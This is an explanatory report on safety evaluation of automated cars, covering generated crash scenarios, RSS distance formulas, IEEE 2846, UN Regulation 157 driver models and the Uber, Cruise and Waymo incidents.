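A generated manoeuvre can look convincing but be impossible for a real car. Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner (2026), in *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested a generator trained on about 44,600 manoeuvres from German motorways. For five of six types of manoeuvre, the share of generated versions that stayed within physical limits was within roughly five percentage points of the share for the recordings.

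The exception was the left cut-through, in which a car crosses several lanes in one movement. The share within the limit for lateral jerk (how abruptly sideways acceleration changes) fell from 98.3% in the recordings to 76.6% in the generated versions. Mammen and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few cut-throughs and that small errors have a large effect on jerk. The shortage of examples may not fully explain the drop, since the share for right cut-throughs fell by only about four percentage points. If the shortage did contribute, such generators will be least reliable for the unusual manoeuvres that testers most want from them.

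A physically possible manoeuvre is not necessarily one that any driver would make. *SaFeR* (2026) therefore restricts a dangerous vehicle to moves that are likely under a model of ordinary traffic. This makes the resulting crashes more believable, but it may also exclude rare behaviour that occurs on real roads.

These methods can produce crashes. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), which uses language models to propose scenarios, averaged 136 collisions per simulated hour, more than three times as many as the earlier method ChatScene. Another method, PAFOT, averaged 179, although its results varied much more. These counts do not measure how many of the collisions a good driver could have avoided, or how many would happen outside the simulator. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a benchmark that tests driving software on unfamiliar simulated situations, does not claim that its results transfer directly to real roads.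 Fremont and colleagues repeated seven selected cases on a track. Testers could do the same with a random sample of the generated crashes to estimate how many would also happen outside the simulator.

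## Safe-distance rules and the model of a careful driver

Testers who generate a simulated crash must decide whether the automated car should have avoided it. That depends on what behaviour the car should expect from other road users and how quickly a good driver would have responded. Engineers and regulators have turned both judgements into formulas with fixed numbers and no machine learning, although the cars that must satisfy them usually use it.

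### A following distance for the worst reasonable case

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at Mobileye, a maker of driving technology, proposed a set of such formulas called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They doubted that simulation could show whether an automated car makes safe decisions. A simulator may predict the accident rate accurately for one version of the car but not for the next, because a new manoeuvre may confuse human drivers in a way nobody modelled. They also ruled out promising that the car would never be in a collision, since no controller can avoid every swerve by a neighbouring car.

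Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is an interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Its five rules require a vehicle not to hit the car in front, not to cut in recklessly, not to assume that others will give way, to take care where visibility is limited, and to avoid any accident it can avoid without causing another.

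The first rule leads to a minimum following distance. In the worst case that the rule considers, the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows. The car behind keeps accelerating until its response time is over and then brakes only as hard as it can guarantee. The gap must be large enough for both cars to stop without touching:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B).

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ (rho) is the response time, a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time, b is the rear car's guaranteed braking, and B is the front car's maximum braking. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

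Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, the response time is 1 s, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s².

| Part of the calculation | Working | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car during the response time | 20 × 1 + ½ × 2 × 1² | 21 m |
| Rear car braking from 22 m/s | 22² ÷ (2 × 4) | 60.5 m |
| Front car braking from 20 m/s | 20² ÷ (2 × 8) | 25 m |
| Minimum gap | 21 + 60.5 − 25 | 56.5 m |

If the rear car's guaranteed braking deceleration is only 3 m/s², as on the slippery road in the first example, the minimum gap rises to 76.7 m.

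### What a car that keeps its distance can promise

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the car in front. A collision can happen only after the gap falls below the minimum safe distance. When the gap reaches that minimum, the rear car can still stop in time if it responds as the formula assumes. It brakes until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and the same argument applies the next time the gap becomes too short.

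This proof covers a single lane in which nobody drives backwards. On wider roads, another car can move into a gap that is already too short. RSS therefore also defines a minimum sideways distance and a proper response for each car, and a driver who fails to respond properly is responsible for the resulting crash. Provided that the bounds hold, a car that follows the rules is never responsible for a collision, and if every road user followed them, there would be no collisions.

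In the example, if the front car exceeds its braking bound of 8 m/s² and brakes at 10 m/s², a car following at 56.5 m hits it at 6.3 m/s (23 km/h). If the front car stays within its bound but the rear car manages only 3 m/s², the impact is at 11 m/s (40 km/h). In the first case, the rear car did everything the rule required, which makes it blameless under RSS but did not prevent the crash.

Wider bounds require longer gaps between cars. With no limit on the front car's braking, the formula gives the same gap as for a stationary car, 81.5 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that normal traffic would be impossible under that assumption, and they want regulators to set reasonable bounds.

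### Formal checks and awkward cases

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) expresses RSS as a hybrid system in KeYmaera X, the theorem prover that Jeannin and colleagues used for aircraft advisories. It proves the model safe and optimal for motion along the road but does not cover sideways motion. The proof also applies to Python code generated from the model. Monitors check whether simulated cars move as the model assumes, and engineers can use any counterexamples to correct a model before verifying it.

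*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) translates the rules into a logic of obligations and permissions, without the equations of motion, so that engineers can work out what the rules imply. Neither kind of check can show that 8 m/s² is the right limit for the car in front.

The proof of the distance formula also assumes that b is smaller than B, a condition that is easy to overlook. Suppose a car that can brake at 8 m/s² follows a lorry whose assumed braking limit is 4 m/s², with the other values unchanged. The formula then gives a minimum gap of 1.25 m, but the real minimum is 7.5 m. In the first second the car may travel 21 m while the braking lorry travels 18 m, so with a gap of 1.25 m they would collide before the car started to brake.

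In other situations RSS is more cautious than most drivers. If a car travelling at 20 m/s merges 30 m ahead of the car in the example, the gap is immediately too short. After its response time, the car behind must brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again, which takes about a second and slows it to 16 m/s. Many people would instead ease off the accelerator and let the gap grow.

The formula also takes the speeds and the gap as known, but a real car has to measure them. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the rule's logical foundations, cites an extension called PURSS that handles uncertain perception.

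### IEEE 2846 and "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour

RSS is one of several safety models for automated cars, and each makes its own assumptions about other road users. In 2022 the engineering association IEEE published a standard, IEEE 2846, that lists the minimum assumptions such a model must consider about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users in a set of common driving scenarios. According to IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), these assumptions concern how pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles move, whether a person or a computer is driving. For the car ahead in the RSS example, the relevant assumption is how hard it may brake.

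"Reasonably foreseeable" puts the bound between typical behaviour and everything physically possible. IEEE wants cars to drive safely without unnecessary restrictions on their behaviour, the same compromise that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues sought. The phrase does not specify a number, so the developer of the safety model has to choose one unless a regulator does so first.

IEEE (2024) added a recommended practice, IEEE 3321, on how to find values for a given situation, update them as the situation changes and validate the values chosen. IEEE warns that following this practice does not guarantee that the whole system is safe.

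Suppose a developer sets the braking limit to cover 99.9% of recorded emergency stops (an invented figure). One recorded stop in a thousand would exceed the limit, and the share could be higher on roads unlike those in the recordings. The standard's main benefit is that an outsider can ask for the limit and the data behind it, although setting limits doesn't account for events missing from the list.

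### The careful driver in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 sets numerical limits for automated lane-keeping systems, which drive on motorways without constant supervision while a driver remains available to take over. The original 2021 version limited them to 60 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists amendments that raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes.

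The regulation requires these systems to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful" human driver. An assessor can apply this to a cut-in, where a slower car moves into the lane ahead, by simulating the same event with a model driver. If the model driver avoids the crash, the crash is preventable and the automated car must avoid it too. If the model driver crashes, the automated car only has to reduce the severity of the crash.

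Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, describe the model driver's response as follows:

1. The other car may wander up to 0.375 m either side of the centre of its lane without causing a reaction.
2. Once it goes further, the model driver takes 0.4 s to perceive the risk and another 0.75 s to begin braking.
3. The model driver brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 s.
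4. Braking builds up over 0.6 s to 7.6 m/s² and stays there.

These delays apply to a driver who is already watching the road, so they are much shorter than the average time drivers need to take over from automation.

*Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (Mattas, Albano and colleagues, 2022) defines the perception step by distance instead of time. The driver perceives the risk after the other car has moved a further 0.72 m sideways, which takes 0.4 s only if the car is moving sideways at 1.8 m/s. In a slower cut-in, this driver reacts later, so two teams testing the "same" careful driver could get different results.

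The main text of the regulation also has a simpler test for cut-ins, based on what a machine can do. If the automated car is closing on the other car at v, and the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s, the crash is preventable when the time to collision is greater than

v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 s.

The first term allows for braking at 6 m/s², and the 0.35 s covers perception and the time the brakes take to reach that deceleration. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the limit is 1.18 s, or a gap of 11.8 m. The automated car is therefore required to avoid a crash if the other car cuts in 12 m ahead, but not if it cuts in 11 m ahead.

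### Anticipation and the Joint Research Centre's comparison

Mattas and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre compared the regulation's two models with RSS and their own Fuzzy Safety Model, using recordings of everyday motorway traffic.

| Model | When it brakes for a cut-in | How hard it brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation 157, simple test | The other car is 0.3 m into the lane and too close | 6 m/s² |
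| Regulation 157, careful driver | The other car has left its wandering zone and a collision is under 2 s away | 7.6 m/s² |
| RSS | The gap is too short both along the road and sideways | At least the guaranteed braking, b |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | The two cars' predicted paths may conflict | Up to 4 m/s² as a precaution, up to 6 m/s² if a crash is imminent |

The first three models either do nothing or brake hard. The Fuzzy Safety Model can also slow gently before an emergency develops, as a defensive driver would. Mattas and colleagues found that slowing early greatly reduced the number of unpreventable cases, and that their model was the best of the four at separating preventable from unpreventable cases.

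A calculation with the simple test shows why anticipation matters. A car closing at 10 m/s needs a gap of 11.8 m. If its driver had braked at 2 m/s² for the previous two seconds, it would be closing at 6 m/s and would need only 5.1 m. An otherwise unpreventable cut-in at 8 m would then be preventable.

This study led to a proposal to regulators to add the Fuzzy Safety Model to Regulation 157, which now contains it alongside the careful-driver model. But the researchers who ran the study had designed the winning model themselves, and everyday traffic contains few emergencies. Olleja and colleagues later tested both models on 38 real near-crashes from a large US driving study. They removed each driver's evasive action from the recording and had each model respond instead. Without any response, 24 of the 38 near-crashes would have ended in a crash.

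| | Careful driver | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which the model braked | 34 | 38 |
| Timing compared with the real driver | later in 27 of 34 | earlier in 28 of 38 |
| Median difference | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

The careful-driver model's three crashes all happened when the other car moved sideways quickly. If the lanes are 3.5 m wide and the cars 1.8 m wide, the other car, at a sideways speed of 1 m/s, is about 0.7 m over the line when the model driver starts to brake. At 2 m/s, the whole car is already in the lane. The model's delay is the same in both cases, although a real driver can see that the second is more urgent.

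The real drivers avoided every crash partly because the researchers had selected only near-crashes. This probably made little difference, since only three of the 685 initial events were crashes. The sample also left out drivers who steered to safety and drivers the original study had recorded as distracted. Two thirds of the drivers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues doubt that the group was more careful than average. A model of a careful driver should therefore have reacted at least as early as these drivers did.

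The Fuzzy Safety Model has the opposite fault of braking too early. In five events it braked more than 2 s before the real driver, and in one it braked for a car two lanes away. A model that slows for every small drift could avoid a crash from a sudden cut-in when no human driver would have, and the regulation would then require the automated car to avoid it too. If the regulator uses the careful-driver model instead, it may excuse a crash that an ordinary person would have prevented.

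### The case for and against fixed numbers

Fixed numbers make a safety claim checkable. An approval authority can give two manufacturers the same cut-ins and repeat the calculation itself, and developers know in advance what their car must achieve. Mattas and colleagues see these as the main advantages of such requirements. Fixed numbers also make mistakes easier to find. Because the regulation states the delays and thresholds of the careful driver model, Olleja and colleagues could show that the modelled driver reacts too late.

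Reasonable people disagree about what each number should be. The RSS example assumed guaranteed braking of 4 m/s² and needed a gap of 56.5 m. With the 7.6 m/s² of the careful driver in Regulation 157, the same formula gives 28 m. That model driver follows other cars at a distance of 2 s, or 40 m at this speed, which is dangerously close by the first calculation but more than enough by the second.

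RSS is supposed to separate assertive driving from aggressive driving, and *Algorithmic Ethics* points out that the line between them depends on what a particular society accepts. Writing that social choice as a constant in a formula can make it look like a measurement. Regulation 157 does not explain where the values in its careful-driver model came from, although Japan's car manufacturers' association has published some of the background. Mattas and colleagues add that requirements of this kind give little indication of how many accidents they will prevent.

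The near-crash evidence is a reason to test the numbers on both emergencies and everyday driving before putting them in a regulation. It is a weaker reason to leave them out, because an assessor would then find it harder to notice if a manufacturer's model of a careful driver reacted half a second late.

### The UN rules adopted in 2026

The UN's newest rules leave most of these numbers to the manufacturer. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle regulations voted for the first global rules on fully automated driving. The forum adopted the same requirements under two international agreements, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 agreement, which does not provide for this.

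The rules were not yet in force in early December 2026. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object to the new regulation, number 185. It takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. Under the 1998 agreement, each country decides through its own procedures how much to adopt, according to the US road safety regulator's *Notice and Request for Comment* (NHTSA, 2026).

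GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the rules rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of cars in use, and a "safety case" (a documented argument that the system is safe). The careful driver remains a general standard. Under a proposed addition to the official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would be asked to explain how they determine what such a driver would do. They may use a model driver, a description of good behaviour or both, and no approach is preferred.

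Some assumptions about other road users appear in the text. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) mentions a table that lists the behaviour of animals in as much detail as the behaviour of pedestrians and cyclists. Experts still disagreed in May about whether animals should count as road users, and some asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises another amendment, proposed two weeks before the vote, that would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of their simulation tools.

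The new rules exclude driver-assistance systems because a person must supervise them. They require an automated system to perform the whole driving task while it is active, and manufacturers must also show that its interactions with users are safe. GlobalAutoRegs reports that under China's new national standard, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027, the car must bring itself to a low-risk state if the user does not take over when asked, changing lanes if necessary. The standard therefore does not depend on the user responding in time, unlike Boeing's assessment of MCAS, which depended on the pilots doing so.

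Manufacturers have also objected to the careful-driver standard, but on different grounds. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US industry group, supported the global rules but complained that the standard has no measurable baseline. It also called the draft's requirement that automated driving "shall not cause collisions" unachievable, citing blocked sensors and the unpredictable behaviour of other people. The group wants objective measures for specific scenarios, but somebody would again have to choose the numbers. The UN group that will continue this work has assessment of the careful driver on its agenda and is due to hold its first meeting on 7–11 December 2026.

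## Three driving incidents outside the model

A model of a careful driver covers only the events its developers thought of. In incidents involving Uber in 2018, Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2025, automated cars met something their designers had left out or had relied on a person to handle. All three companies used machine learning, but the failures came largely from rules and procedures that engineers had built around it.

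### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph (20 m/s), with an employee in the driver's seat to supervise it. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

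Uber's software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its past positions and the usual goal of its class, such as following the lane. Two rules caused trouble for anyone crossing away from a crosswalk:

- The software did not give such a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road. It could still predict a crossing from the person's speed, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.
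- When an object's class changed, the software discarded its past positions. With only one position it could not calculate a speed, so it often treated the object as stationary.

| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 s | other | stationary |
| 4.2 s | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 s | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | switches between vehicle and other | switches between the two paths above |
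| 2.6 s | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 s | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | bicycle | in the car's path |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. It recognised an emergency 1.2 s before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 m/s² or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second in an emergency, because false alarms could otherwise make it brake hard unnecessarily. After that second, the car would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer do so, so the car sounded an alert 0.2 s before impact and began to slow gradually. It hit her at 39 mph.

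A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the discarded positions mattered more than the one-second wait. When the wait began, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact, and braking at once within Uber's limits would have cut the impact speed only to between 30 and 35 mph. At 2.6 s before impact, the car was about 50 m away and could have stopped in about 42 m within the same limits. A correct prediction at that moment would therefore have prevented the crash without emergency braking.

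The Volvo that Uber had modified also had its own emergency braking. Accounts of the crash disagree about who disabled it, but the NTSB attributes the decision to Uber. Volvo had enabled Uber to configure the car so that Volvo's system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between two commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

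### Automation complacency

Uber knew that people cross away from crosswalks. It used motorised dummies to train its operators for this, and operators told investigators that they met such pedestrians on the road. The company relied on the operator to handle what its software did not, and its procedures required operators to watch the road with their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake.

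The operator was streaming a video on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, including about five of the last six seconds before the crash. She began to steer 0.02 s before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 s to notice the pedestrian and start responding. A driver who waited for the car's alert would have had 0.2 s, while drivers in the takeover experiments described earlier needed 2.7 s on average.

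The NTSB attributed the operator's inattention to automation complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little, usually because it rarely fails. Researchers have found it in air traffic control, aviation and industrial monitoring. People are also worse at detecting rare failures than frequent ones. She had already completed the 11.2-mile test route 73 times with the software driving.

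Operator complacency can cancel out an improvement in the software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and the operator misses 5% of these mistakes. One mistake then goes uncorrected every 20,000 miles. If engineers make the mistakes ten times rarer, but the operator becomes complacent and misses half of them, one still goes uncorrected every 20,000 miles. An analyst who still assumed a 5% miss rate would calculate one every 200,000 miles.

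Uber had evidence that its assumption about operators was weak. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, even though supervisors rarely checked the videos from inside the cars. In autumn 2017, it also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, the impaired pedestrian's decision to cross there, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

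After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its class changes and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It removed the one-second wait, kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on, put a second operator back in each car and installed cameras that sound a warning when the driver looks away. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version of the software braked more than 4 s before the original time of impact and avoided the pedestrian. This shows Uber had fixed this fault, but it is little evidence of how the software would handle other unusual situations.

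### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi ran her over, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 ft (6 m) while trying to pull over. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its response, and the firm's report includes a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines in the two documents.

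| Time from contact with the taxi | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 s | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk against the signal |
| −5.3 s | She leaves the taxi's lane |
| −4.7 s | She stops in the Nissan's lane, blocked by oncoming traffic |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the taxi's lane, 6.6 m from the point of contact |
| −0.25 s | The taxi's software commands braking and steering |
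| 0 s | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 s | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 s | The taxi starts to pull over |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect to the taxi |
| 8.8 s | The taxi stops for good |

The taxi had tracked the pedestrian and the Nissan correctly before they collided, and its predicted paths for them were consistent with a collision. But the software checked each path only against the taxi's own route. It did not account for the possibility that two other road users might hit each other and one might then enter the taxi's lane.

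Exponent concluded that the taxi might not have been able to avoid the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her, and that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided her either. Koopman argues that the taxi had several earlier reasons to slow down. Its speed more than doubled while she was crossing its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be gone in time. Exponent's figures support Koopman on what a machine could have done. A brake command as late as 0.78 s before contact, which was 2.1 s after the Nissan hit her, would have prevented the taxi's collision. Exponent estimates that a person takes 2 to 3 s to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, which would usually be too slow. A computer already tracking both the pedestrian and the Nissan could have responded faster.

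### The person under the taxi

The dragging is easier to judge, because both reviews agree that an attentive human driver would have stayed put. The taxi's collision software selected a response based on which side of the car had been hit. The pedestrian was low and close to the front, where the laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, so the software placed her beside the taxi and recorded a side impact. The taxi then pulled over instead of making the emergency stop it would have made for a frontal collision.

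The software failed to represent a person under the taxi. After the impact it no longer tracked her, although a side camera showed her lower legs throughout. The software was wrong about where she was. It also misclassified her, but Exponent found that this did not cause the pull-over, because the collision software treated anything other than a vehicle as a person. The taxi was already in the outermost lane and had no need to move, but its map had mislabelled the edge of the lane.

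The taxi stopped because her body made its wheels turn at different speeds, which the software classified as a fault in the car. According to Koopman, the taxi might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 ft (30 m).

Cruise's remote staff might have prevented the dragging if the taxi had waited for them, but it stood still for only about 0.05 s. The staff connected within 5 s and could see and hear what had happened, but by then the taxi was already moving. Koopman recommends waiting briefly for remote assistance after any collision, and suspects that public criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic had encouraged Cruise to move its cars quickly. Pulling over, like the fallbacks for the taxiing aircraft, is safe only in some situations.

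Cruise employees called the sequence of events an "insane hypothetical", according to Koopman. A rule based on reasonably foreseeable behaviour might also exclude a pedestrian thrown from the next lane. But a rule about what to do after a collision does not depend on predicting how it happened. It could keep the car still until someone has established where the person is.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* describes the fault as the car pulling over when it should have stayed still. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it said the company had not disclosed the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the first meetings with regulators. In those meetings, staff played or tried to play the full video but did not mention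 the dragging. The law firm did not find that they had intended to mislead anyone. Cruise accepted the conclusions, said it had updated the software and replaced several senior managers, and maintained that the first impact was unavoidable. It later ceased operations.

### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut, 2025

The third incident was caused by a power cut and required no unusual human behaviour. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions with their hazard lights flashing, and some blocked other traffic.

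Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. A car sometimes also asks remote staff, who do not normally drive it, to confirm its choice. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when it had few cars, and says they worked well in smaller outages. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed and some answers came late.

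Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) reconstructs the evening from the mayor's text messages to Waymo's chief executive:

- At 4 p.m., Waymo told a newspaper that it was still serving the city.
- At 5:46 p.m., the mayor reported that a Waymo car was blocking a fire engine on its way to an active fire.
- At 6 p.m., Waymo paused its service.
- At 8:24 p.m., after a phone call with the mayor, the chief executive wrote that all the reported locations were clear and the remaining cars had pulled over or were returning to base.

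At a later city hearing, described in CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*, officials discussed 63 reported cases of cars stopped in junctions. Waymo said about 70 people were on duty at any one time to help its entire fleet and that demand had overwhelmed the system. It apologised for being hard to reach that night. The fleet had more than 2,500 cars, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), or about 36 for each person on duty.

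CBS News also reports that the mobile network failed and cut the cars off from Waymo. In its account, Waymo mentions only the backlog. If both happened, extra staff would have solved only part of the problem, because a car without a connection cannot receive an answer.

### Enough staff until every car asks at once

Waymo's account doesn't give the number of requests or the waiting times, but an example with invented numbers shows how such a backlog forms. A company has 400 cars, each of which requests help once every four hours on average, independently of the others. The cars send an average of 100 requests an hour. Each request takes a minute to answer on average, so five staff can answer 300 an hour. Standard queueing formulas show that only about 3% of requests have to wait, and those wait 18 s on average.

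Then the power fails, and 200 of the cars reach dark traffic signals and ask for confirmation in the same minute. Five people each answer one request a minute, so the last car waits about 40 minutes and the average car about 20. To answer every car within two minutes, the company would need 100 staff.

The queue also refills. If each car reaches another dark signal five minutes after leaving the last one and sends another request, each of the 200 cars repeats a cycle of about 40 minutes, standing still for 35 of them, until the power returns.

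An analyst who checked only the ordinary workload would find staff idle two thirds of the time. If requests arrived independently at 100 an hour, 200 would practically never arrive in one minute. Assuming independence is the same mistake as multiplying the probabilities of two missed takeover requests, because a single cause produces all 200 requests.

Having the cars send fewer requests helps as much as hiring more staff. If the 200 cars send a request at only one dark signal in ten, they send about four a minute, and the same five staff answer them after an average wait of about half a minute. Waymo took this approach by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". Safety then depends more on the car's own decisions at those junctions, and the change is an improvement only if staff had rarely needed to correct them.

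Even the example makes a queue clear too quickly, because it treats each car separately. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, pointed out that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may then have to free particular cars first, and answering requests in the order they arrive could give a car permission to move while another car still blocks it.

### What regulators did next

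California's two robotaxi regulators, the Department of Motor Vehicles and the Public Utilities Commission, said they were looking into the power-cut incident. The department was also drafting rules on the safety, accountability and responsiveness of remote drivers. Experts disagreed about what the rules should require. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Reuters that companies need backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Koopman wanted proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued at the time of the hearing that less human involvement would be safer and that the cars could have pulled over without a connection.

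ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reported that stalled Waymo cars had contributed to gridlock during that year's Fourth of July celebrations. The mayor asked California for statewide standards covering emergencies and major events. The December update addressed power cuts, so it would not necessarily help in streets crowded for a holiday. Later in July, Pho's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026) described proposed federal standards to stop robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.

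In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways, the most severe measure against the company. Waymo said the order followed encounters with roadworks on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

### The companies' safety records

Three incidents are too few to estimate a failure rate, particularly when they come from three companies and are known in detail because they were serious. Uber's records list 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test cars in self-driving mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car. In two, the Uber car hit something, once after its operator had swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle. The other two were vandalism.

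Cruise described the 2023 collision as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. One event is too few to estimate the underlying rate precisely. If such injuries happen at random, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one per 900,000 miles to one per 200 million miles.

Waymo has far more data. Its cars had driven more than 100 million miles autonomously by the time of the power cut, and it was operating in 15 US cities by August 2026, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that, according to company data, Waymo's cars are much less likely than human drivers to cause crashes with serious injuries. It also summarises a CNN investigation that found that the cars had disrupted emergency services and had close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

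Both findings can be true, because a crash rate does not include incidents such as a fire engine stuck behind a stationary taxi, and a good average over all roads can hide poor performance at roadworks, which make up a small share of the miles.
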